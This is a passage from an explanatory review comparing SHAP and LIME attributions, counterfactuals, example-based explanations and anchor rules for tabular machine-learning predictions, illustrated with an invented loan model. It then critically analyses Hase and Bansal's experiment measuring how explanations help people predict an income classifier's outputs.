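# Feature attributions, counterfactuals, examples and rules compared: experiments on explaining tabular predictions

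## Four ways to explain one loan decision, and how understanding is measured

Tabular data have a row for each person or case and a named column for each recorded fact, such as income, debt or the number of late payments. Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models that turn such a row into a prediction, for example that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Many of these models combine hundreds of decision trees or thousands of numerical weights, too many for a person to follow from input to output. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one prediction at a time.

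Experiments that show people explanations of tabular predictions often use four formats. A feature attribution gives each input feature a signed number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case that would have received the opposite prediction. An example-based explanation shows similar or typical cases alongside the one being explained. A rule explanation is an if-then statement, and the model nearly always gives the same prediction when the rule's conditions hold. All four can be true of the same prediction and still leave people with different ideas about the model. Experiments are needed to find out which ideas people form, and working through one small case by hand makes those experiments easier to follow.

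### An invented loan model

The lender, the model and the people in this example are invented. The model computes

score = 0.3 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.6 × late payments

with income and debt in thousands. It approves a loan if the score is above 0 and otherwise refuses. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 2 late payments gets 0.3 + 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the model refuses the loan.

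Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so anyone who has the formula above needs no other explanation. Suppose that neither the applicant nor the loan officer ever sees the formula, as is usual for people dealing with a complex model.

### Feature attributions: SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, borrows an idea from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players; here the players are the features and the proceeds are the prediction. Start with a person who knows nothing about the applicant and can only expect an average score. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far each one moves the expectation. The order may matter, so average each feature's effect over all possible orders:

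φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The average applicant in this example has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 0.5 late payments, which gives a score of 1.5. Learning that this applicant earns 40 lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1.0. The debt of 15 lowers it to 0.5, and the two late payments lower it to −0.4. The attributions are therefore −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.9 for late payments. Adding the features in any other order gives the same attributions, because in this model no feature's effect depends on the others. For a linear model with independent features,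 the formula simplifies to the feature's coefficient times its difference from the average, which for late payments is −0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.9. The absolute values of the attributions give a feature importance ranking, with late payments first and the other two tied.

The attributions and the starting value add up to the actual score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property, give a missing feature zero, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. For linear models, their paper gives the intercept as the starting value, but local accuracy requires the average score. Adding the three attributions to the average of 1.5 gives −0.4, whereas adding them to the intercept of 0.3 would give −1.6. The number of feature subsets doubles with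 each added feature, so exact computation becomes impractical when there are many. SHAP software therefore relies on sampling and on shortcuts, some of which assume independent features.

LIME, the other common method, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the answers. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

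Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

with a limit on how many features g may use. Here f is the model under study, x the original case, z an altered copy, D a distance and σ the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of g are the explanation. On the loan model a fit to the raw features simply returns the slopes 0.05, −0.10 and −0.6. The last of these differs from SHAP's −0.9 because it measures something else: the cost of one more late payment, where −0.9 is the cost of having 2 instead of the average 0.5. For a curved model the slopes hold only near the case. They also depend on which copies the sampling happened to produce, an uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines in detail.

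### Counterfactual explanations and DiCE

A counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant describes the nearest case that the model would have approved. With one fewer late payment, the score is +0.2, so the explanation is "With one late payment instead of two, you would have got the loan." This case is the nearest, at one step away, if a thousand of income, a thousand of debt and one late payment each count as one step. If only income changed, it would have to rise above 48, and if only debt changed, it would have to fall below 11.

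Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the format while examining what European data protection law requires of automated decisions. Their search looks for a case x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part pulls the model's output towards the desired value y′, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The second part keeps x′ near the original. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median.

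The choice of d can change the explanation completely. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would bring each student to an average prediction. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, an unscaled distance gave a grade-point average of 1.5 and an almost unchanged exam score. For another, it gave an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the first student's grade-point average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score moved to 34. The choice also matters for the loan applicant. If incomes typically vary by 16 thousand and late payments by one, an income rise of a little over 8 thousand has a scaled distance of about half, while a change of one late payment has a distance of one, so the "nearest" change is now the higher income.

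One counterfactual is also a thin description of a model with several routes to approval. DiCE, a software library that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, generates several at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ it minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

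The three parts reward a flipped outcome, closeness to the original, and variety. The determinant, det(K), rewards variety because it is zero if two of the counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. For the loan applicant, a varied set might contain one counterfactual with one fewer late payment, another with an income of 49, and a third with a debt of 10, all with positive scores.

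Mothilal and colleagues point out that a counterfactual is always true of the model because it reports an actual output, while LIME and similar methods approximate the model. But a counterfactual may not be useful in practice. It might require undoing a late payment, which the applicant cannot do, and unconstrained searches also produce counterfactuals that change the applicant's race or combine a higher degree with a lower age. DiCE lets users prevent particular features from changing or set limits on them.

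### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

Example-based explanations come in two main kinds. Nearest neighbours are the past cases with the smallest distance to the present one. The refused applicant might see these three:

| Income | Debt | Late payments | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 14 | 2 | refused |
| 38 | 12 | 1 | approved |
| 41 | 16 | 2 | refused |

The person in the middle row resembles a counterfactual, except that this is a real past case and no search was done to keep the change small. All three features differ from the applicant's, so a reader can't tell from the row alone which difference mattered.

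Prototypes are typical cases chosen to represent a group. MMD-critic, which Mothilal and colleagues describe, picks prototypes from the data together with "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built prototypes into the model. Their neural network g maps a case x to a point in an internal space, measures its similarity to each stored prototype p as exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²), and predicts the class of the most similar one, so the prototype shown to the user determined the prediction. The three neighbours in the table, however, played no part in the loan decision and show only how the model decided other people's cases.

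### Rules, precision and coverage

The usual method for rules comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough, with high probability, to fix the prediction whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe a rule A for a case x:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random case z that meets A

coverage(A) = probability that a random case z meets A

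The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising candidates and estimates their precision by querying the model. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a precision of 0.95.

Suppose the method splits income at 40, debt at 15 and late payments at 2. Its rule for the refused applicant is then that the model refuses anyone with an income of at most 40, a debt of at least 15 and at least 2 late payments. Everyone who meets these conditions scores −0.4 or lower, so the rule's precision is 100 per cent. The rule needs all three conditions. Without the income condition, it would cover a person who earns 55 and whom the model approves at +0.35. Without the debt condition, it would cover someone who owes 5 and scores +0.6, and without the late-payment condition, someone who has no late payments and scores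 +0.8. Such people are not rare in a population that averages 10 in debt and 0.5 late payments, so no two of the conditions would reach 95 per cent precision.

Each added condition can reduce a rule's coverage, the share of applicants it applies to. If 30 per cent of applicants meet the first condition, 20 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, and the three are independent, the rule applies to 0.6 per cent of applicants. Low coverage is typical near the decision boundary, where the model's output flips. Ribeiro and colleagues show a man whom their model gives a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000; his anchor has nine conditions and describes few people besides him. Rules are shorter far from the boundary. An applicant with six late payments and an average debt would need an income above 86 for approval, so "six or more late payments" might be enough as a rule.

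### What the explanations imply for a second applicant

A new applicant has an income of 46, a debt of 15 and 2 late payments. The score is −0.1 and the model refuses the loan. Could a person who has studied the first refusal but has never seen the formula predict this refusal?

The rule does not help here, because 46 is above its limit of 40. A person who applies it as written can at least see this, and answers "I don't know".

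The person can get the right answer from the attributions if they also know the average applicant and assume that each effect is proportional to the distance from the average. An income 10 below average lowered the first applicant's score by 0.5, so an income 4 below should lower it by 0.2, and 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.1. But the attributions don't support that assumption. A second model could treat every income from 45 upwards as 50 and every income below 45 as 40, and otherwise be the same. Measured against the same average applicant, the first applicant's attributions are again −0.5, −0.5 and −0.9. The new applicant now scores +0.1, so the second model approves someone the first model rejects, even though both models give the same explanation for the first applicant.

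Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of model such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing as a guide to the model's behaviour. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction, and SHAP is among the methods covered. The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do on ordinary loan data. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what you want to know about the model, then querying it repeatedly.

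The counterfactual shows a person that one fewer late payment would have been enough for approval. The new applicant still has two, so someone who assumes that nothing else matters will correctly predict a refusal. The same reasoning fails for an applicant who earns 49, whom the model approves. A set of counterfactuals from DiCE that includes the income of 49 corrects this mistake but can lead to another. Mothilal and colleagues tested counterfactuals by replacing the person with a simple program that gives each new case the outcome of the closest example it has. The new applicant's income of 46 is closer to the approved 49 than to the refused 40, so the program would wrongly predict approval. A person who assumes only that more income never hurts can tell that the income needed for approval is somewhere between 40 and 49, but not exactly where.

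Of the three neighbours, the closest two were refused and are five and six steps away, while the approved one is twelve steps away. A reader would naturally guess refusal, which is right, but that guess assumes the model treats similar applicants alike. The model approves an applicant with an income of 49 and the same debts and late payments, even though that applicant has the same two closest neighbours.

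Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Anchors* that linear explanations have unclear coverage, meaning that people cannot tell how far from the original case the weights still hold. They measured the effect with simulated users on real data. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts bad loans, anchors gave the right prediction for 99.3 per cent of the cases they applied to, and each applied to 28.4 per cent of cases on average. LIME weights, applied to every case regardless of distance, were right for 79.9 per cent. For a similar model that predicts reoffending, anchors were right for 94.8 per cent of the cases they applied to, but each covered only 4.8 per cent of people on average. The simulated users were programs, which apply rules without mistakes and have no common sense about when weights stop being valid, so these figures measure what the explanations contain but don't show how people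 use them.

### When a large weight does not change the decision

Attributions describe the model's score, but lenders, patients and applicants mostly care about the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a feature can have a large weight without changing the decision.

Suppose the loan model gives a score of −1.4 to an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and 2 late payments. The attributions are −1.0 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.9 for late payments. Raising the income to the average of 50 removes one of the two largest attributions, but the score is then −0.4, which is still a refusal. Moving any two features to their averages would lead to approval, but moving only one would not, and the three attributions alone do not show this.

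The problem is worse when features interact. One constructed example in the paper has three yes-or-no features, all present, and the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. A score of at least 1 gives a positive decision. Adding A₃ raises the score by 20, 10 or 0, depending on which features come before it, and its Shapley value is 10, compared with 6 for each of the others. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because the score has already reached 1 if A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ adds nothing if both are absent.

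Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in this example, so A₃ correctly drops out. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct two more models with the same weights. In one, removing either A₁ or A₂ reverses the decision, whereas the first model required removing both. In the other, removing A₃ alone reverses the decision even though its weight is zero, because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel out in the average. In every case, the problem arises because averaging over orders loses information about which combinations matter.

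They then looked for the same pattern in 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, using a simulated lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 23 per cent. SHAP ranked the loan amount first in all four refusals they show. One of these refusals had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, with only one in common. For one applicant, they let only income and loan amount vary. SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5, and changing either one alone would have secured the loan. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed the same.

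This argument is sound against reading weights as instructions, but it is weaker as a case for counterfactuals in general, because counterfactuals also depend on a choice of comparison. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of features whose replacement by some default value reverses the decision. When the default was the average, one applicant's loan was $16,122 above it, and that alone explained the refusal. When the default was the value expected of similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 too large and was no longer part of the explanation. Income, $32,568 below the expected value, became the only reason. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also state that weighting methods were never designed to explain decisions.

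Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether top-ranked features on common income and credit datasets were necessary or sufficient for a prediction. A feature value is necessary if changing it alone can change the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the prediction whatever else changes. The top features from LIME and SHAP were often neither. On two of the three datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any one of the top three. In a hospital admission model with over 200 features, the top-ranked features depended on the method. DiCE ranked triage measurements highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic facts. An experiment that compares attributions with counterfactuals therefore also compares particular methods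 under particular settings.

Two papers connect feature attributions with counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) replaces SHAP's reference, the average applicant, with a set of counterfactuals. If the reference for the first loan applicant is the same person with one late payment, income and debt get 0 and late payments get −0.6, which identifies the feature whose change would have worked. The attribution doesn't show in which direction to change that feature, so the method adds this separately. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley attributions equal a score based on how often each feature changes across them.

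### Understanding, prediction and error detection

Whether an explanation helped depends on what it was meant to enable the person to do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Doshi-Velez and Kim, sorts evaluations into three kinds: real users on real tasks, people on simplified tasks, and tests without people. The DiCE evaluation, which used a program as a stand-in for a person, is of the third kind. Experiments with people on tabular predictions have mostly measured one or more of three outcomes.

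Understanding, in the narrow sense, means knowing how the model works, that is, which features it uses, in which direction each one pushes the prediction, and which count for more. Experimenters test it with factual questions about the model, or ask people how well they think they understand it. These two measures are not interchangeable. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

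The second outcome is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for new cases, such as the applicant who earns 46. Experimenters have to test people on cases that weren't explained to them, because many explanations reveal the output. They also have to include cases where the model is wrong. If the model is nearly always right, a person can score well by guessing who would repay, without understanding the model.

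In counterfactual simulation, people predict the model's output for an edited version of a case they have already seen. Despite the similar name, it is a test, and it can be run without showing anyone a counterfactual explanation. For example, an experimenter could show people the first applicant's attributions, the rule or the three neighbours, then ask what the model would do if the same applicant owed 9 instead of 15. The model would approve, at +0.2. According to Hase and Bansal, Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that people edit the case themselves until the output changes. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits and asked only for predictions, which is easier to run with many people. The design is still used, now also for language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, a model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the new answer first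 without an explanation and then with one. The explanation is measured by the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

Detecting errors is a different skill. Suppose the first applicant would in fact have repaid. The attributions would be the same three numbers, one late payment fewer would still give +0.2, and the rule would still have a precision of 100 per cent, because precision measures agreement with the model, not with the facts. Wachter and colleagues likewise note that a counterfactual describes the system's prediction, which need not match reality. Neighbours are a partial exception if they are shown with their actual outcomes, but a lender has no repayment record for people it refused, and a single approved neighbour who repaid is weak evidence.

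People can combine an explanation with knowledge from other sources. Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for LIME on this, arguing that a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu can judge whether they are good reasons. A loan officer who sees −0.9 for late payments, and knows that both were the bank's mistake, has grounds to overrule the refusal. An officer without that knowledge would not have those grounds, even with the same explanation.

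Error detection means rejecting or correcting the model's prediction when it is wrong, and overreliance means following a wrong prediction. Two people can have the same overall accuracy but differ in both. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person who always follows it is right 80 times and catches none of the 20 errors. Another person catches 10 of the errors but wrongly overrules the model in 10 of the cases where it was right, so is also right 80 times.

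## Predicting an income classifier with five kinds of explanation

In 2020 Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation by how much each improved people's predictions of a model's output. Their tabular model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. It used US census records from the Adult dataset, with columns such as age, education, marital status and working hours, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The dataset had 15,682 records, and the network classified 83.49 per cent of its test cases correctly. Hase and Bansal also ran the experiment on film review excerpts, which a second network classified as positive or negative.

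Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and approximations. Participants came in person for $15 an hour, and each learned one explanation method and took a screening test on it. Two failed the screening, and Hase and Bansal dropped a third person's data because that person finished so quickly, which left 29. Ten of these took part again with a different dataset and a different method, bringing the total to 39 user tests and 2,166 responses, of which 1,022 concerned the income model. The five methods and two datasets made ten combinations, and just under four people on average tested each one.

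### What each group saw

The LIME group saw five features with their weights, the intercept (labelled "baseline evidence"), the sum of the weights, and the total. The Anchor group saw an if-then rule.

Decision Boundary is a counterfactual explanation that also shows the steps from the original record to the altered one. The method makes 10,000 altered copies of a record and keeps those that get the opposite prediction. It picks the one with the fewest changed features, breaking ties by how close the copy is to the original in the network's internal representation. It then orders the changes by choosing, at each step, the one that moves the model's score least, and shows the score after each change. Participants saw at most the last four steps.

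The Prototype group saw the most similar stored case, the score for the predicted class, and up to six numbers for how much individual features contributed to the match. Because this explanation combines an example with feature weights, its results only partly reflect the effect of examples. A fifth group saw a Composite, which showed all four explanations side by side but included only the final set of changes from the Decision Boundary route.

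LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary explained the network described above. Prototype is a separate model and explained its own predictions. It classified 81.90 per cent of the test cases correctly, slightly fewer than the original network. For the Composite, Hase and Bansal built a second prototype model on the original network's frozen inner layers, so that its prototypes would reflect the same network as the other three explanations.

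### Two tests, each taken twice

The forward simulation test had four phases. Participants first studied the records of 16 people from the income data, including each person's true income class and the model's prediction. They then put the records away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new people, depending on how much time they had. Next, they studied the same 16 records again, now with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, they again predicted the model's output for the same new people, without access to the records or explanations. The change in accuracy from the first round of predictions to the second estimates the effect of the explanations.

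In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw a record, its true class, the model's prediction and an edited copy of the record, and had to predict the model's output for the copy. They did this for 32 pairs, or 16 if time was short, then repeated them all with an explanation of the original prediction beside each pair. They never saw an explanation of the prediction for an edited copy. A program made the edits by giving one to three randomly chosen features random new values, so an edited record might not resemble any real person.

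The forward test required more memory than the counterfactual test. In the forward test, people had to use what they had learned from 16 explanations without looking back at them, and some told the experimenters that this was hard. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation while they answered.

### What the four controls prevent

Participants never predicted a case whose own explanation they had seen, so they could not read the answer from the probability that LIME prints. In a later experiment, participants did see explanations for the cases they were predicting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, asked 38 people to classify irises from a table of four measurements. Participants saw LIME weights for the flower in question, similar flowers, or no explanation. Both formats beat no explanation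 (p = .002 for LIME and .040 for similar flowers), with no significant difference between the two. But the researchers told participants that positive weights pointed to one species and negative weights to the other, and used six flowers for which both explanations pointed to the true species. A participant could therefore do well by checking the sign of the largest weight, without learning anything that would help with the next flower.

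Testing people before they see any explanations separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the examples. On the income data, people averaged 70.74 per cent on this first test, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The Composite raised this by 0.33 points. An experimenter who tested people only after the explanations and compared their scores with guessing would have credited the Composite with a gain of about 21 points. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation experiment had this control. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the same before-and-after measure on seven tabular datasets, including Adult income, but with AI models making the predictions instead of people.

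Balancing the sample by model correctness prevents people from scoring well through knowledge of the subject alone. On an ordinary sample, a person who could tell who really earned over $50,000 would match the income network 83.49 per cent of the time. In the experiment, that person would score 50 per cent, because correct and incorrect predictions of each class were equally common. The model's prediction changed for half of the edited records, so always answering "no change" would also score 50 per cent. Because the model was wrong on half of the original records, compared with about one in six in normal use, the 70.74 per cent figure does not show how well people would predict its output for ordinary applicants.

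Requiring an answer on every case keeps narrow explanations from looking better than they are. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with people, they let participants skip cases. Someone who answers only when a rule applies can look almost perfect while leaving most cases unanswered. If they must answer every case, their score also includes their guesses on the rest.

Hase and Bansal's conclusion that any improvement in the second round is due to the explanations alone is a little too strong. People also saw the same examples and answered the same questions a second time, and no group did this without explanations. Practice probably added little, since the Composite and Prototype groups had the same practice and hardly improved on the income data. But the estimate for any one format could still include some effect of practice.

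### Results for the income model

The table gives the change from the 70.74 per cent baseline, with both tests pooled.

| Explanation | Responses | Change in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 179 | +11.25 | +2.4 to +20.1 | .014 |
| Decision Boundary | 182 | +5.27 | −4.8 to +15.4 | .271 |
| Anchor | 215 | +5.01 | −3.6 to +13.6 | .234 |
| Prototype | 192 | +1.68 | −8.4 to +11.8 | .711 |
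| Composite | 254 | +0.33 | −10.0 to +10.6 | .952 |

LIME raised people's accuracy from 70.74 to 81.99 per cent, the highest in the experiment, and this was the only change whose interval excluded zero. On film reviews, where the baseline was 62.67 per cent, the changes ranged from −1.93 points for Decision Boundary to +3.80 for the Composite. LIME added 0.99 points, and none of the changes was significant. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) repeated the forward test on text and also found very little change in people's accuracy after the explanations.

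LIME's two results may differ because the data take different forms. Every income record has the same columns, so a weight for being married in one record is relevant to the next, while a word that mattered in one review may never appear again. This guess fits the numbers, but the experiment did not test it.

Hase and Bansal also split the same responses by type of test, pooling the income data with the film reviews. On counterfactual simulation, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.53 percentage points from a baseline of 63.13 per cent (p = .032). Composite raised it by 7.36 points, Anchor by 5.66, LIME by 5.25 and Decision Boundary by 2.48, but none of these four gains was significant. On forward simulation, from a baseline of 69.71 per cent, LIME raised accuracy by 5.70 points and Anchor by 0.86, while the other three groups did slightly worse after seeing the explanations. None of the changes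 on forward simulation was significant.

### Did LIME win?

The experiment supports the claim that LIME helped compared with no explanation, but not the usual reading that LIME is the best format for tabular data. Hase and Bansal tested each method against its own baseline and never against another method. A rough calculation from their intervals, which treats the groups as independent, gives LIME a lead of 6 points over Anchor (interval −6 to +19) and 11 points over the Composite (−3 to +24), the widest gap in the table. All the groups answered the same questions, so the true intervals may be somewhat narrower, but a 6-point lead would still be hard to distinguish from no lead.

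Even the comparison with no explanation is weaker evidence than p = .014 suggests. That result is one of ten, from five methods on two datasets, and the analysis did not correct for multiple tests. If none of the five explanations helped on either dataset, ten independent estimates would still produce at least one p-value of .014 or lower about 13 per cent of the time. A Bonferroni correction would require p below .005. Prototype's p-value of .032 comes from a second set of ten estimates made from the same responses, and ten independent estimates would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 28 per cent of the time.

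The number of people, which matters more than the number of responses, was also small. One person gave up to 64 responses, so the 179 behind LIME's result come from a handful of people. The intervals allow for this by resampling people as well as questions, but resampling a handful of undergraduates is a weak guide to how other people would have done. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals are wide. They also checked whether groups might have improved simply because they were unlucky in the first round. This can't explain much, because the largest gains came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above the overall average or within 1.15 points of it.

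A separate problem with Prototype's low score on the income data is that its group predicted a different model, which may have been easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The analysis estimated each group's first-round accuracy partly from the other groups' scores, because nobody had seen an explanation yet. This is reasonable for groups that predicted the same network, but less reasonable for the Prototype group.

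The two significant results both come from pooled data, which limits what they show. LIME's 11.25-point gain combines predictions about new people and edited records, so it doesn't show that LIME helped with each, although the paper's summary of findings reads that way. Prototype's 9.53-point gain combines income records with film reviews. Hase and Bansal write that it did well on counterfactual tests in both, but they give only the combined figure. Its overall change on the income data was 1.68 points, so if it helped with edited records by anything like 9 points, participants must have become worse at predicting new people. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the case they are predicting.

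### Why a total might help with an edited record

In this invented example, the income model gives a person a 60 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and LIME shows an intercept of 0.35 and these weights: married +0.20, university degree +0.12, works 50 hours a week +0.06, no investment income −0.05, aged 28 −0.08. The weights sum to 0.25, which brings the total to 0.60. If the person's hours are changed to 40, taking away the 0.06 leaves 0.54, still above a half, so the prediction should stay the same. If "married" is changed to "never married", taking away 0.20 leaves 0.40, so the prediction should flip. Without the total, a reader could tell from the weights that marriage counts for more than hours, but not whether changing either would be enough to flip the prediction.

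A rule for the same person might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone who is married and has a degree. The rule still applies after the change in hours, because both conditions still hold. It doesn't cover the change in marital status, although a reader might guess that breaking the rule flips the prediction. Hase and Bansal describe the same difficulty with a film review that began "A bittersweet film". The anchor was the word "bittersweet", and the edit replaced it with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. LIME did no better on that review. Its intercept was 0.91 and every weight was below 0.04, which implied that the prediction would not change, but it flipped. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after the explanations, and accuracy was no higher than in the first round for any method.

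LIME gives a weight for the old value, so the reader has to guess the weight of the new one. One review in the experiment contained the word "cynical", with a weight of −0.18, and had a total of 0.41, which meant a negative prediction. The edited version replaced "cynical" with "crass". Removing the −0.18 gives 0.59 and a positive prediction, but a sensible reader would expect "crass" to have a negative weight too. With tabular data, the reader needs similar background knowledge, for instance that "divorced" is probably closer to "never married" than to "married" in its effect on the model.

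There is some independent evidence that people reason this way. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that in think-aloud sessions with tabular data, every student who saw signed attributions came to rely on adding them up. But the 2020 results don't show that LIME was especially good for edited cases, because with both datasets pooled, its gain was about the same on edited cases (5.25 points) as on new ones (5.70). To test whether the total helped, an experimenter would have to show some people the weights with the total and others the weights alone.

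### Weights against rules in 2026

Nobody appears to have rerun all five formats on the income data. The closest later experiment on tables, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compares two of the families. Its 340 participants were recruited online, after a comprehension check had excluded another 300 people. Each participant worked with one of two datasets, wine quality or edible mushrooms, cut down to six features. They saw weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two that varied from one question to the next. Neutral labels, "Type 1" and "Type 2", kept people from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms, which partly serves the same purpose as balancing by correctness did in 2020.

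Each person answered 40 forward questions and 40 counterfactual ones, some with the explanation shown and some without. The counterfactual task was Doshi-Velez and Kim's harder version, in which people edit the input themselves. In this experiment, they changed a single feature.

| Task | Data | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, explanation hidden | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Forward, explanation in view | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
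| Counterfactual | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

These are the significant differences between the two formats. They did not differ significantly on the counterfactual task with the mushroom data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say the rules probably did better on the mushroom data because the relationships in that dataset are less linear and its tree was slightly smaller. If they are right, LIME's good results in 2020 could have depended partly on the income data, and a different dataset might have favoured the rules.

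People who had learned the tree also did much worse from memory than with it in front of them, scoring 63.9 rather than 78.7 per cent on mushrooms and 63.9 rather than 74.8 per cent on wine. People who had learned the weights did about equally well either way. In the 2020 experiment, Anchor's gain was 0.86 points in the forward test, when explanations were out of sight, and 5.66 points in the counterfactual test, when they were in view. Both gains are compatible with zero, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the later result.

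However, *Rules or Weights?* is not enough to explain the results on the income data. Its weights and trees describe the whole model, whereas LIME and anchors describe one prediction at a time. A person who sees 16 separate anchors has much more to piece together than a person who sees the same tree 40 times. The experiment also had no group without explanations. People answered some questions with the explanation hidden, but only after studying it, so the experiment compares weights with rules but does not measure what either adds to plain examples.

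### Ratings of the explanations

Each time participants in the 2020 experiment saw an explanation, they rated it from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The experimenters told them to judge how well it gave the model's reasons, even if the model was wrong. On the income data, LIME got the highest average rating, 5.36, followed by the Composite at 5.10, Anchor at 4.99, Decision Boundary at 4.61 and Prototype at 4.20. The Composite ranked second in the ratings but last in the change in accuracy. People seem to have valued seeing four explanations at once, though there is no sign that it helped them predict.

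For the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal could compare each rating with the same person's answer to the same question. In the 515 responses on the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The range for the film reviews was nearly the same, from −2.9 to +5.2. They found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but note that they have not shown the absence of a link. The data do not exclude an increase of 5 points per step, which would be a strong relationship on a seven-step scale.

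Later experiments with more people make the finding more credible. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age to claim US Social Security pensions for individuals and couples described in small tables. After each practice case, a third got a useful explanation, a third got an empty one that added no information, and the rest got none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with them, but people with useful explanations made smaller errors on the later test than people with empty ones (p = .0025). They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. These explanations taught people a task with a known best answer, and learning of that kind is easier to check than an understanding of someone else's model.

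Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, come closer to the original question, although they used time series rather than tables. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's output from highlighted stretches of a curve, and varied how much of the highlighting was in the right place. Across all conditions, five ratings of the explanations correlated with prediction accuracy at .24 or less. The correlations were between .28 and .43 when the highlighting was entirely correct, but mostly near zero when it was less correct. In the least correct condition, people were right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

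## Counterfactuals, rules and examples as ways to learn a simple system

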